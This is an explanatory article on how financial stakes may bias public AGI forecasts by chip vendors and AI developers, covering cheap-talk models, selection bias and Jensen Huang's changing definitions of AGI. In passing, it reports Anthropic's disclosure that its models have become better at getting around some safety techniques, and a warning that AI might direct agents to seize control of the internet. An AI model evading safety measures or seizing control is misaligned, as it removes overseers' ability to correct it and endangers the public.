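# Conflicts of interest in public forecasts of artificial general intelligence by chip vendors and AI developers

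## Who predicts AGI and what they stand to gain

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to the launch of OpenAI's new AI model, GPT-6 Astra, by declaring that artificial general intelligence had arrived. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he noted that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 were due to come online soon.

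Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human ability across most cognitive or economically valuable work. Many of the people the press quotes most often on when AGI will arrive run companies that sell AI chips, sell AI models or raise money to build them. A TechSpot reporter wrote that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang sounded like someone "just trying to sell more Nvidia chips". That suspicion is reasonable, and it applies to many other forecasts. It is harder to determine whether such interests distort predictions, in which direction, and by how much.

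### Terms

Speakers use "AGI" loosely, so a forecast means little without the speaker's definition. TechSpot's reporter describes it as the point at which AI performs "a broad range of intellectual tasks" at least as well as a human, which is a lower bar than doing most economically valuable work that well. He adds that few people agree on where to draw the line. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Masayoshi Son of the investment group SoftBank predicted AGI by 2030, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, think it is already here. They may disagree about the technology or only about what the word means. OpenAI and Microsoft also wrote the term into a commercial contract.

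A *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated AI milestone, will arrive. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, gave one without relying on the term AGI. He warned that in six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

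A *stake* is anything of value to the forecaster that depends on what listeners come to believe. Shares the forecaster plans to sell next month are a stake, because their price will depend on what buyers think then. A bet that AGI will arrive by 2030 is not, because persuading other people does nothing to improve its payoff. Shares held for many years fall somewhere in between.

A forecaster has a *conflict of interest* when a stake could lead them to depart from what the evidence supports, whether or not it does. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a conflict of interest when she recommends one, even though the patient may need it. Huang's position at Nvidia is likewise a reason to check his claim about AGI, but it is not evidence that the claim is false or that he doubted it when he made it.

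An *interested forecaster* has a material stake in how listeners receive the forecast, and a *disinterested forecaster* has none. Interest is a matter of degree, and few people who comment on AI for a living are completely disinterested. Academics have reputations to protect and perhaps grants to win, and critics of the industry have audiences, some of which pay them. These stakes are small compared with a chipmaker's revenue.

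Forecasters with a stake in AGI also tend to know things that others don't. Developers see their models months before the public does, and chip vendors see their customers' orders. Ignoring these forecasters would remove much of the bias from the public discussion, but also a lot of information.

### From belief to chip sales

The path from beliefs about AGI to chip company revenue starts with investors. A share in an AI developer is a claim on profits that the company has mostly not made yet, so its price depends on how capable investors think AI will become, and how soon. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. In November it reportedly raised a further $11 billion, in a round expected to value the company at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic went public that same month. Its value fell by about $260 billion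 in one afternoon, from $2.01 trillion shortly before noon to roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Nothing connects that fall to views on AGI in particular, but it shows how much money can depend on investors' opinions.

Developers spend much of the money they raise on computing power, and they have promised to spend far more. OpenAI has over $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments, according to a press report that Deutscher cites, and annualised revenue of about $50 billion. The commitments equal more than thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Singh puts Anthropic's commitments at nearly $901 billion in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*. To meet these commitments, both companies need very fast growth, or investors who continue to expect it.

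Developers rent a large part of their computing power from cloud companies, which buy chips from Nvidia for their data centres. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the revenue a year earlier. Data-centre sales made up $107.6 billion of the total, or about 93%. Net income was $65.3 billion. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre sales, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's securities filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

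According to the same summary, Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which is more than nine months of revenue at the current rate. A chip vendor in that position has a stake in future demand as well as present sales, because it has to make commitments before all of its customers have paid. Chip vendors also invest some of their money in their own customers. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia was a cornerstone investor in Anthropic's share offering.

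The weakest link is the first, between belief in near AGI and investment. An investor can buy Anthropic shares because its sales are growing, without any view on AGI. Deutscher puts the rise in its quarterly revenue at 1,127% over a year. OpenAI's reported valuation is about 25 times its annualised revenue. That valuation depends on a lot of growth, but it could be right even if AI becomes an enormous business and still falls short of human ability in many kinds of work. Belief in near AGI supports demand for chips, but so do several other beliefs, and we can't tell from the valuations how much each contributes.

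### Who gains, and in which direction

The table lists the main stakes. The directions follow from what each group earns and owns, not from measurements of what its members say.

| Forecaster | Gain if listeners expect AGI soon | Direction of the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Chip vendors | More orders for data-centre chips, higher share price | Short, provided that AGI seems to need many more chips |
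| Model developers | Easier fundraising, higher share price, recruits, customers | Mostly short; long or vague when regulation or a missed date is the worry |
| Cloud companies | More demand for rented computing, support for heavy capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) | Short as sellers of computing; weaker or reversed as buyers of chips |
| Employees with equity | Higher value of their shares or options | Short until they sell |
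| Investors | Higher value of what they hold | Short after buying; long before buying |

Nvidia profits from demand for chips rather than from AGI itself, so it benefits most from forecasts that AGI is close, or has just arrived, and takes huge amounts of computing to build and run. A forecast that a clever algorithm will produce AGI next year on a few hundred old chips would hurt the company. A chip vendor's claims about how much computing AGI needs therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the date it predicts.

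Which AGI forecasts benefit an investor depends on whether it has already bought in. A fund that hopes to buy in at the next round wants a low price, so it gains if other bidders think AGI is decades away. Once it has bought, it gains if others think AGI is near. Even existing owners don't always want the highest possible valuation. Deutscher relates that before Anthropic's listing, one shareholder reportedly suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion than the $1.5 trillion the company hoped for.

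Employees and other early holders may keep their stake long after a company goes public. AP's *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's offering consisted of 980 million shares, of which existing stockholders supplied only about 24 million. At the offer price of $83, those 24 million shares were worth roughly $2 billion, a tiny part of the company's value. Nearly all of the existing holders' wealth in Anthropic therefore still depended on what later buyers would pay. Job titles don't reliably show who has a stake either. Nvidia announced that Huang has since resigned as chief executive and as a director, but a founder who keeps his shares after leaving keeps most of his financial interest in the company.

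The rows also overlap. Google builds its own AI models, rents out computing power, buys Nvidia's systems and was another cornerstone investor in Anthropic, a direct competitor. It is therefore hard to work out which forecasts would serve a Google executive's interests at any given time, and saying that "the industry wants short timelines" oversimplifies those interests.

### Reasons to prefer a long or vague timeline

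Fear of regulation is the clearest reason for a developer to play down how close AGI is. A chief executive who tells legislators that his company will build something smarter than people within two years gives them a reason to regulate it. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and that this could bring "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" (quoted in Ortutay). However, a large developer might welcome rules that burden its smaller rivals more, and a short, frightening timeline would then help it argue for them.

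AI developers and chip vendors also have a reason to be cautious in their forecasts, because customers may wait for better products. A business that expects a far better model next year may put off a large contract this year, and a cloud company that expects a far better chip may delay its order. Sellers in any fast-moving market face this problem. It is unclear how often it has changed what an AI company says about AGI, and the argument that it has is based only on incentives. It probably matters less when customers are short of computing power and can't wait.

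Forecasters also risk embarrassment if they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be vague. "Within a few years" is much harder to check than a named year and excites investors nearly as much, particularly if the speaker never defines AGI. Declaring that AGI has already arrived is similarly safe, because no future date can pass without it and critics are left to argue about definitions. I expect that having a stake in a forecast makes people vague at least as often as it makes them falsely precise, and vagueness is harder to correct for because there is no number to adjust.

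### Warnings of danger: marketing or candour

Many predictions that AGI will arrive soon come with a warning about its dangers, and people disagree sharply about the purpose of these warnings. Some critics call them advertising. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can double as a sales pitch for the technology's power. A machine that could end humanity could presumably also do a lot of profitable work. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who issue these warnings mean that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment, and that the talk of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI also generate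 press and impress potential investors.

Anthropic's listing gives this camp some evidence. Ortutay notes that the company presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, so the warnings clearly did not scare buyers off. It is less clear that they attracted any, because the company's fast revenue growth could also explain the demand.

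The other camp sees such warnings as candour that could put off investors, rather than as advertising. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some of its own staff share the concern. Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. By Ortutay's count, risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX.

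But the page count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the law requires companies to disclose risks when they sell shares, and a thorough list helps protect them if shareholders later sue. Voluntary warnings are stronger evidence because the speaker has more to lose by giving them. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

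In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said publicly that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects that forecast but values Coxon's account for what it reveals about the views of people inside the two companies. If Marcus is right, at least some of the fear is sincere. A sincere warning can still be mistaken, and it can still help to sell shares. Serazio's argument is mostly about the effect of the warnings, so it still applies even if every speaker is sincere.

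The dispute matters for timelines because a warning of extinction within ten years includes a forecast that extremely capable AI will exist by then. If the warning helps the speaker's company, that date deserves the same skepticism as any other short timeline from an interested forecaster. If it invites regulation and frightens customers, it is closer to a *statement against interest*, which harms the speaker if people believe it, and it deserves more weight. The same warning may help the company in a meeting with investors and hurt it in front of a legislature. The view that these warnings are marketing explains fairly well why they have done the companies so little commercial harm, but not why people who have left those companies repeat them.

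## How a financial stake can change a forecast: the theory

Three chief executives could all publicly predict AGI within three years, but differ in what they believe or why they believe it. One may privately expect it to take ten years. Another may sincerely expect it in three, because her fortune depends on it and she has examined the evidence against it more harshly than the evidence for it. The third may have expected it before she had any fortune, and started her company for that reason.

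*Strategic bias* means saying something one doesn't believe because one benefits from saying it. *Motivated belief* means sincerely believing something because it suits one's interests. *Selection* is bias in whose forecasts the public hears. Optimists join, fund, lead or speak for the field more often than pessimists do, so the forecasts in circulation tend toward early dates even if nobody has distorted their own forecast. The table shows how an observer who could follow one forecaster for years, in public and in private, might tell the three apart.

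| Route | Private belief and public forecast | When the forecaster gains a stake | When the forecaster gives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic bias | Differ | Only the public forecast moves | The public forecast moves back |
| Motivated belief | Agree | Both move | Both may drift back, perhaps slowly |
| Selection | Agree | Neither moves | Neither moves |

People who join an AI developer acquire shares and see unreleased models at about the same time, so either could cause a shift towards earlier forecast dates. A better test would compare recruits who receive shares with recruits who see the same models but receive cash instead. Departures are also informative, but someone who keeps warning about AI after leaving a developer, as Jacob Coxon has, may have formed that belief there or held it before joining.

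Motivated belief is the hardest route to detect from outside, because the forecaster isn't lying. An executive who has convinced himself of a date will give his friends the same date and may well spend his own money on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* lists wishful thinking and self-serving bias among the possible reasons why AI researchers give earlier dates than other people, but can't separate their effects from those of selection. The most direct evidence on motivated belief comes from experiments that assign people a stake at random.

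### Cheap talk

Economists' standard model of strategic bias comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). It describes *cheap talk*, meaning messages that the listener can't verify and that carry no direct penalty if false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, where speakers can withhold information but can't lie. A chip company chief executive's predicted date for AGI is cheap talk, unlike the company's audited sales figures, which are close to verifiable disclosure.

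Let x be the nearness of AGI, on a scale from 0 (far) to 1 (near). The speaker knows x, but the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the speaker's message, the listener forms a belief y and acts on it. The listener's loss is (y − x)², so he wants to be accurate. The speaker's loss is (y − x − b)², so she wants him to believe x + b, which overstates the nearness of AGI by b. Both know b.

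To put this in years, let 1 stand for today and 0 for fifty years from now. A bias of b = 0.05 then means the speaker wants the listener to expect AGI two and a half years too early. This conflict of interest is mild, and the speaker and listener still agree that the forecast should be earlier if AGI is nearer.

Even so, complete honesty can't last. If the listener believed every message, the speaker would report x + b. A listener who realises this will subtract b from whatever the speaker reports, but then the speaker gains by adding 2b, and so on. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a presidential adviser who favours military intervention but, instead of admitting it, says that the conflict is very serious.

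At the opposite extreme, the speaker says the same thing whatever she knows and the listener ignores her. Economists call this *babbling*. It is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

Some information can still get through if the speaker is vague. Suppose she divides the scale into N intervals and reveals only which one contains x. The listener's best belief is then the midpoint of that interval. If x lies on the boundary between two intervals, the speaker must be indifferent between the two messages. If she preferred one, she would also send it for values just across the boundary. Her preferred belief, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that this makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it.

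The interval lengths must add up to 1, which limits the number of messages. If the lowest interval has length d, the lengths of N intervals add up to Nd + 2N(N−1)b. Because d must be positive, N messages are possible only when 2N(N−1)b is below 1. With b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the maximum is three. The three intervals have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47.

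| Message | Values of x | Actual time until AGI | What the listener comes to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Far off" | 0 to 0.13 | 43 to 50 years | 47 years |
| "In between" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 27 to 43 years | 35 years |
| "Soon" | 0.47 to 1 | 0 to 27 years | 13 years |

"Soon" covers more than half the range of possible arrival times. A speaker who knows that AGI will arrive next year and one who knows it will take twenty-five years will both say "soon", because the listener would not believe anything more precise. Dean (2017) points out in *Cheap Talk* that the names of football teams would work just as well as the words speakers actually use.

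The vagueness of the messages keeps the speaker honest. Suppose she knows that AGI is 27.5 years away and wants the listener to expect it in 25. The truthful message, "in between", leads him to expect it in 35 years, ten years later than she wants. "Soon" would lead him to expect it in about 13, nearly twelve years earlier than she wants. She would like to exaggerate slightly, but she tells the truth because the only exaggeration available would put his estimate even further from the one she wants.

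The listener knows what "soon" covers, so over many such conversations his beliefs are neither too early nor too late on average, but they are imprecise. His typical error (the root mean square) is about 6.3 years, compared with 14.4 years if he had heard nothing and zero if the speaker had been both honest and credible. The speaker loses as well. If she could credibly commit to telling the exact truth, the listener's belief would always be 2.5 years later than she wants, whereas with the three messages it typically misses her target by 6.8 years. In this model, then, a company would benefit from a credible way of giving up control over its own forecasts.

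A larger bias allows fewer messages. A bias of 0.01, or six months on this scale, allows seven, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only babbling. The intervals also get longer towards the speaker's preferred end, so an interested forecaster can be fairly precise only about bad news. If a chip vendor said that AGI was at least forty years away, for example, listeners would have little reason to doubt it.

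The model has several equilibria, including babbling, and the three-message equilibrium is the most informative of them. Economists usually focus on it because both sides prefer it, and Wolitzky describes later work that gives this choice some formal support. The interval structure isn't special to this example, since Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria take this form under much more general preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but they corrected the errors and the theorem stands.

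The more serious qualification is that speakers have different aims. A founder who will hold her shares for decades might want investors to be only slightly too optimistic, since wild optimism could lead her company to build data centres that it can't fill. Someone who plans to sell next month wants investors to be as optimistic as possible. She will give the same message whatever the truth is, so investors learn nothing from it on this single question. Many real forecasters probably fall between the two.

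Someone who cares only about making a sale can still be credible when she compares options. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of such a seller with two goods. She gains nothing by saying that both are excellent, but buyers can believe her when she says which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, an AI executive's opinion that software engineering will be automated before plumbing may deserve more trust than the date she predicts for either, provided she doesn't profit more from one than from the other. Wolitzky warns that such results may not hold if the seller even slightly prefers one option.

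### Naive listeners and unknown biases

Many people who hear AGI forecasts don't know what the speaker owns, or don't allow for it. If everyone believed the speaker completely, she would say x + b, and with b = 0.05 they would all expect AGI up to two and a half years too early. That error is smaller than the skeptical listener's typical 6.3 years, because skepticism removes the bias but also prevents the speaker from passing on most of what she knows.

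Taking a forecast at face value does little harm only when the speaker's bias is small. A speaker who always wants listeners to expect AGI as soon as possible would convince a naive listener that it is already here, whatever the truth. On the fifty-year scale, that listener's typical error would be about 29 years, twice that of a listener who ignored the speaker.

Real audiences contain both skeptical and credulous people. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarises a model by Kartik and colleagues in which some listeners are credulous or lying carries a penalty. If the scale has no upper limit, speakers can exaggerate everything they say, and skeptics can still work out the truth while credulous listeners are misled. Timelines do have a limit, because nobody can forecast an arrival earlier than today. Exaggerated forecasts would cluster at "very soon" or "already here", and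 even skeptics could no longer tell them apart.

The listener may also be unsure how biased the speaker is. In a version of the model by Morgan and Stocken, which Blume and colleagues also describe, some speakers have no bias but the listener can't tell which. An unbiased speaker can then communicate the truth exactly when it lies far enough from the end that biased speakers favour. For example, listeners can fully believe a disinterested researcher who says that AGI is a long way off. If she discovers that it is close, listeners can't tell her from someone selling chips, so other people's conflicts of interest make her evidence less useful.

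Hearing from several interested speakers should help, especially if they benefit from different beliefs. Wolitzky shows that in theory two biased experts can reveal everything if the listener responds to any disagreement between them by adopting a belief that both dislike. Investors seem unlikely to behave this way. A more practical approach is to look for claims on which a chip vendor and a large buyer of chips agree.

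### Reputation

Forecasters also care about looking competent and honest. Blume and colleagues cite a model by Olszewski in which a speaker who wants strongly enough to seem honest reveals everything. The wish to look competent has less reassuring effects. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied forecasters who don't care what their audience does with the forecast and only want to seem well informed.

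Suppose the consensus date for AGI is 2040, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and the two are equally reliable, so her honest forecast is 2035. If the public believes she reports honestly, it will infer from a forecast of 2035 that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she expects the true date to be about 2035, and she will look best informed if the public thinks her evidence pointed close to the true date. She therefore wants the public to think it pointed to 2035. An honest forecaster with that evidence would choose the midpoint between 2035 and 2040, so she announces the middle of 2037, which is closer to the consensus than her honest forecast, even though nobody has paid her to change it.

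This *herding* works only if the public is naive. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when the public understands the incentive, forecasts are no longer shaded towards the consensus but become less precise. In one equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether her evidence lies above or below the consensus. Her forecast is then vague like the messages in cheap talk, but because she wants to look clever, not because she has a financial stake.

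Contests push forecasters away from the consensus. If only the most accurate forecaster wins fame, forecasters gain little from being right alongside everyone else, so they put extra weight on their own evidence. In the example above, the contest equilibrium moves the announcement from 2035 to about 2034. Forecasters who know they are unusually able also have a reason to exaggerate their differences from the consensus, since better-informed forecasters stray further from it on average. Reputation alone could therefore make AGI forecasts too conventional or too bold, depending on how the public rewards forecasters.

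Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately leave out forecasters who profit from the investment decisions their forecasts influence. Their results therefore fit an academic or a bank's economist better than a chip executive, whose concern for reputation competes with a direct financial stake. They also assume that everyone eventually observes the outcome. That assumption is weak for AGI, so reputation influences those forecasts much less.

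The risk to an executive's reputation may not deter a biased forecast, partly because the damage would come years later. Suppose a missed forecast would cost him $100 million in lost reputation ten years from now. Discounted at 10% a year, that is about $39 million today. If there is only a one in three chance that people will then agree he was wrong, the expected cost falls to about $13 million. An executive with $10 billion of shares would gain $20 million if his forecast raised their price by 0.2%. These figures are invented, but most realistic ones would give a similar result for someone with a large holding and a distant forecast date.

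The loose definition of AGI weakens the penalty further, because an executive whose date has passed can say he meant something more ambitious. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) noted that no AGI forecasts had been resolved, so nobody's record could be judged. Even if AGI clearly arrived, that single event would not show whether someone who had given it a 30% chance by that date had forecast well.

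Short-term, specific forecasts leave the speaker much more exposed to being proved wrong. Dario Amodei will probably still be running Anthropic when his six-to-twelve-month warning can be checked, although his use of "might" gives him some protection.

Sarma and colleagues point out that people with stakes in AI companies may have an incentive to distort prediction markets, where participants trade on the outcomes of future events, to influence the public story about timelines. This could weaken the stronger discipline that betting seems to offer by making wrong forecasts cost money. Markets on distant questions often have little money in them, which makes them cheap to move, and someone with billions of dollars in AI shares could treat a loss of a few thousand as an advertising expense.

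### Selection without any dishonesty

The public can hear dates that are too early even without these incentives. Suppose 1,000 people study the prospects for AGI, and the evidence, properly weighed, supports 2045. Each person makes an honest but noisy estimate. The estimates follow a bell curve centered on 2045 with a standard deviation of ten years, so the group as a whole is unbiased.

Now suppose that the most optimistic tenth start AI companies. Everyone in that group expects AGI before about 2032, and their average forecast is roughly mid-2027, more than seventeen years too early. The other 900 people average 2047, only two years too late, because the same total error is spread over nine times as many people. If journalists interview only founders, the public will hear a badly biased forecast, even though every founder is sincere and none changed their mind after receiving shares.

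This selection bias is larger for hard questions, where informed people disagree widely, as they do about AGI. If better evidence cut the standard deviation from ten years to five, the founders' average would be about nine years early instead of seventeen. Buyers at auctions face the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

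The example assumes that founders trust their own estimates. A founder who knew that 900 equally well-informed people expected a later date would have good reason to move most of the way towards their date, but someone inclined to do that may be less likely to start a company. The example also assumes that optimism is unrelated to knowledge. If people start AI companies because they understand the technology better, part of the gap between their forecasts and other people's reflects expertise, and correcting for the whole gap would discard information. AI Impacts raises this problem with its own estimate that the selection effect among AI researchers is in the range of decades.

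Published forecasts can also skew early because people who expect AI sooner have more reason to mention it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and who each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the rest have no reason to. All ten dates average about 2050, but the five published dates average about 2025.

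Both filters can operate without a financial stake. For instance, people who fear that AGI is close are more likely to work on AI safety and to warn the public. Disclosing what forecasters own would expose some strategic bias but would do almost nothing about selection. Asking people who didn't volunteer a forecast would address selection.

### Forecasts that help cause what they predict

Forecasts may also affect when AGI arrives, a possibility the discussion above leaves out. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down.

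Moore's law is the best-known example. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate, and he predicted that this would continue. The industry came to treat the prediction as a schedule, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment have to start work years before their customers need the equipment, so they used the schedule to set their targets. Chipmakers expected their rivals to keep to the schedule and feared falling behind. According to Sarma and colleagues, the US industry association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans.

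Moore had a stake in his forecast because he worked in the chip industry, but the forecast held up for decades. Unlike AGI forecasts, it concerned a quantity that anyone could count, and people could check it against each new generation of chips. If the industry had fallen well behind, everyone would have known within a few years. A forecast of AGI in 2035 can attract investment for a decade before anyone finds out whether the target was realistic.

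The effect on accuracy depends on how strongly progress responds to investors' expectations. Suppose that AGI would arrive in 2045 if nobody tried to hurry it, and that for each year earlier investors expect it, they provide enough money to bring it forward by six months. An executive who persuades them to expect it in 2035 will then bring it forward to 2040. His forecast was ten years too early when he made it but ends up only five years too early, so part of its apparent accuracy comes from the money it raised. The forecast would come true in full only if progress responded twice as strongly. It may not respond that strongly, because extra money can't buy a scientific idea that nobody has had.

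Believing a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. If a forecast of imminent AGI alarms legislators enough to restrict development, it may delay AGI. A forecaster who issued the warning to cause that delay would be pleased if AGI did not arrive by the predicted date, even though the forecast would be wrong.

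## What Nvidia's chief executive has said about AGI

Jensen Huang had run Nvidia for 33 years when he resigned in November 2026. In his last three years there, he went from forecasting AGI within five years to announcing that it had arrived, and Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. Because he discussed AGI often, his record is a natural place to look for the effects of a financial stake on forecasts. The main difficulty is that he rarely defined AGI the same way twice.

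### Five years, if AGI means passing tests

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2023, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Huang whether AGI would arrive within ten years. According to Business Insider, Huang said it would, depending on the definition. He suggested defining it as software that takes many tests of basic intelligence and gets results "fairly competitive to a normal human". Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive' AI comes with caveats* reported that he expected such software within five years. Although demand for Nvidia's AI chips was already high, Huang also volunteered a weakness of the technology, saying "We can't reason yet". When asked how soon that would change, he answered only "We'll see" (Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years*).

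Huang spoke at an economic summit at Stanford University on 1 March 2024, the day Nvidia's market value reached $2 trillion. *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* (Nellis, 2024) quotes his guess that in five years AI would do well on every test anyone could list. This standard was stricter than the one at DealBook because it included specialist medical exams. Huang said AGI might be much further away by other definitions, because scientists still disagree about how the human mind works and engineers need a defined goal. He also told the audience that Nvidia sold "the world's first quarter-million-dollar chip", according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, an account by the summit's host, SIEPR.

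One of Huang's answers at Stanford comes close to a statement against interest. Asked how many more chip factories the AI industry would need, he said it would need more, but that better chips and algorithms would limit the number. He claimed to be improving computing "by a million times over 10 years", or roughly fourfold every year. At that rate, a customer could do the same work next year with a quarter of the chips. A chip vendor has reasons not to point this out. However, the remark also advertised how fast Nvidia's products were improving, and more factories could have meant more chips from competitors.

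### Two declarations of arrival

In March 2026, the month of Nvidia's annual GTC conference, Huang appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman asked how long it would take an AI system to "essentially do your job", by which he meant starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman offered a range of five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*).

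Huang reasoned that Fridman had said a billion dollars but "didn't say forever". An AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, and the business might then fold. Its sales would exceed a billion dollars, though sales are not the same as a company's value. Huang called this possible but named no AI-run company that had done it. He was impressed by the popularity of agents, particularly those built with OpenClaw, an open-source platform that developers were using to launch social apps, as TechSpot reported at the time. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

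Fridman had asked about Huang's own job, so by that part of the definition the answer was no. Huang could say yes only by focusing on the billion dollars and counting a company that failed soon afterwards. Kahn (2026) argues in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that the zero-percent remark shows Huang knew AI still lacked the breadth of human ability, and that he must have foreseen the headlines. Kahn is probably right about the headlines, since Fridman warned Huang on air that the claim would excite people. But a person can sincerely believe that an agent could produce a short-lived hit but not build Nvidia.

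On 26 August 2026, during Nvidia's quarterly call with investors, Huang said that AI had already achieved AGI "for many tasks", then dismissed such milestones as "kind of senseless". He thought it mattered more that AI was doing useful work and that its tokens, the small units of text that models process, were profitable. He added that with more computing power, the industry could produce more profitable tokens (Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*). Someone who doesn't sell chips could agree with much of this. Eric Hal Schwartz's TechRadar column *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter, and he may be right* also argues that how people use imperfect AI matters more than whether it qualifies as intelligent. But the argument also serves Nvidia's interests, because customers who accept it can have a reason to buy more chips even if they don't believe in AGI.

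Eleven days later, Huang posted on X about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president had already presented as the start of an "AGI era". "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years," he wrote. "AGI has arrived." He did not define AGI. Two of the post's five sentences were about Nvidia hardware. One named the Grace Blackwell systems that OpenAI had used for training, and the other announced how many more chips were coming. TechSpot noted that Astra had near-perfect scores on several tests but trailed Anthropic's Claude in other areas.

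### How a new definition turns a forecast into a success

Huang's claims became bolder between 2023 and 2026, and they also became harder to check.

| Date | What would count as AGI | When | What would prove him wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Roughly normal human results on tests of basic intelligence | By November 2028 | Poor results on such tests after that date |
| March 2024 | Good results on every test anyone can list | By March 2029 | One test on which AI still does badly after that date |
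| March 2026 | Starting and running a billion-dollar company, however briefly | Already here | Very little, because he said only that it was possible |
| August 2026 | Success at "many tasks" | Already here | Nothing, because he didn't say which tasks |
| September 2026 | Not stated | Already here | Nothing |

Huang's 2026 declarations that AGI had arrived don't show that his two earlier forecasts, of AGI by 2028 or 2029, came true early, because by 2026 he meant something different by AGI. AI has improved very quickly at tests, and the earlier forecasts may well come true on time or ahead of it.

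Declaring that AGI had been achieved would have been much harder under either of two other definitions available in March 2026. Kahn describes a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers, published days before the podcast, that an AI system should count as AGI only if it at least matches the median adult in each of ten mental faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had also divided intelligence into ten areas and scored AI models against a well-educated adult. The best model it tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, scored 57%, though models have improved since then.

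Choosing the definition late can help a forecaster a lot. Suppose there are five reasonable definitions of AGI, and each has a 30% chance of being met by a certain date. A forecaster who commits to one in advance has a 30% chance of being right. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one is met is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so a forecaster who waits to choose will usually be able to claim success. In practice the advantage is smaller, because definitions overlap and an AI system that meets one is more likely to meet the others, but it disappears only if either all of them are met or none are.

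Huang didn't plan all of this. Fridman supplied the billion-dollar test and called it a ridiculous definition himself, and Huang had been telling audiences since 2023 that the answer depended on what they meant by AGI. His September post is harder to excuse, because nobody had asked him a question and he left out the qualification he had made for three years.

### No danger and no slowdown

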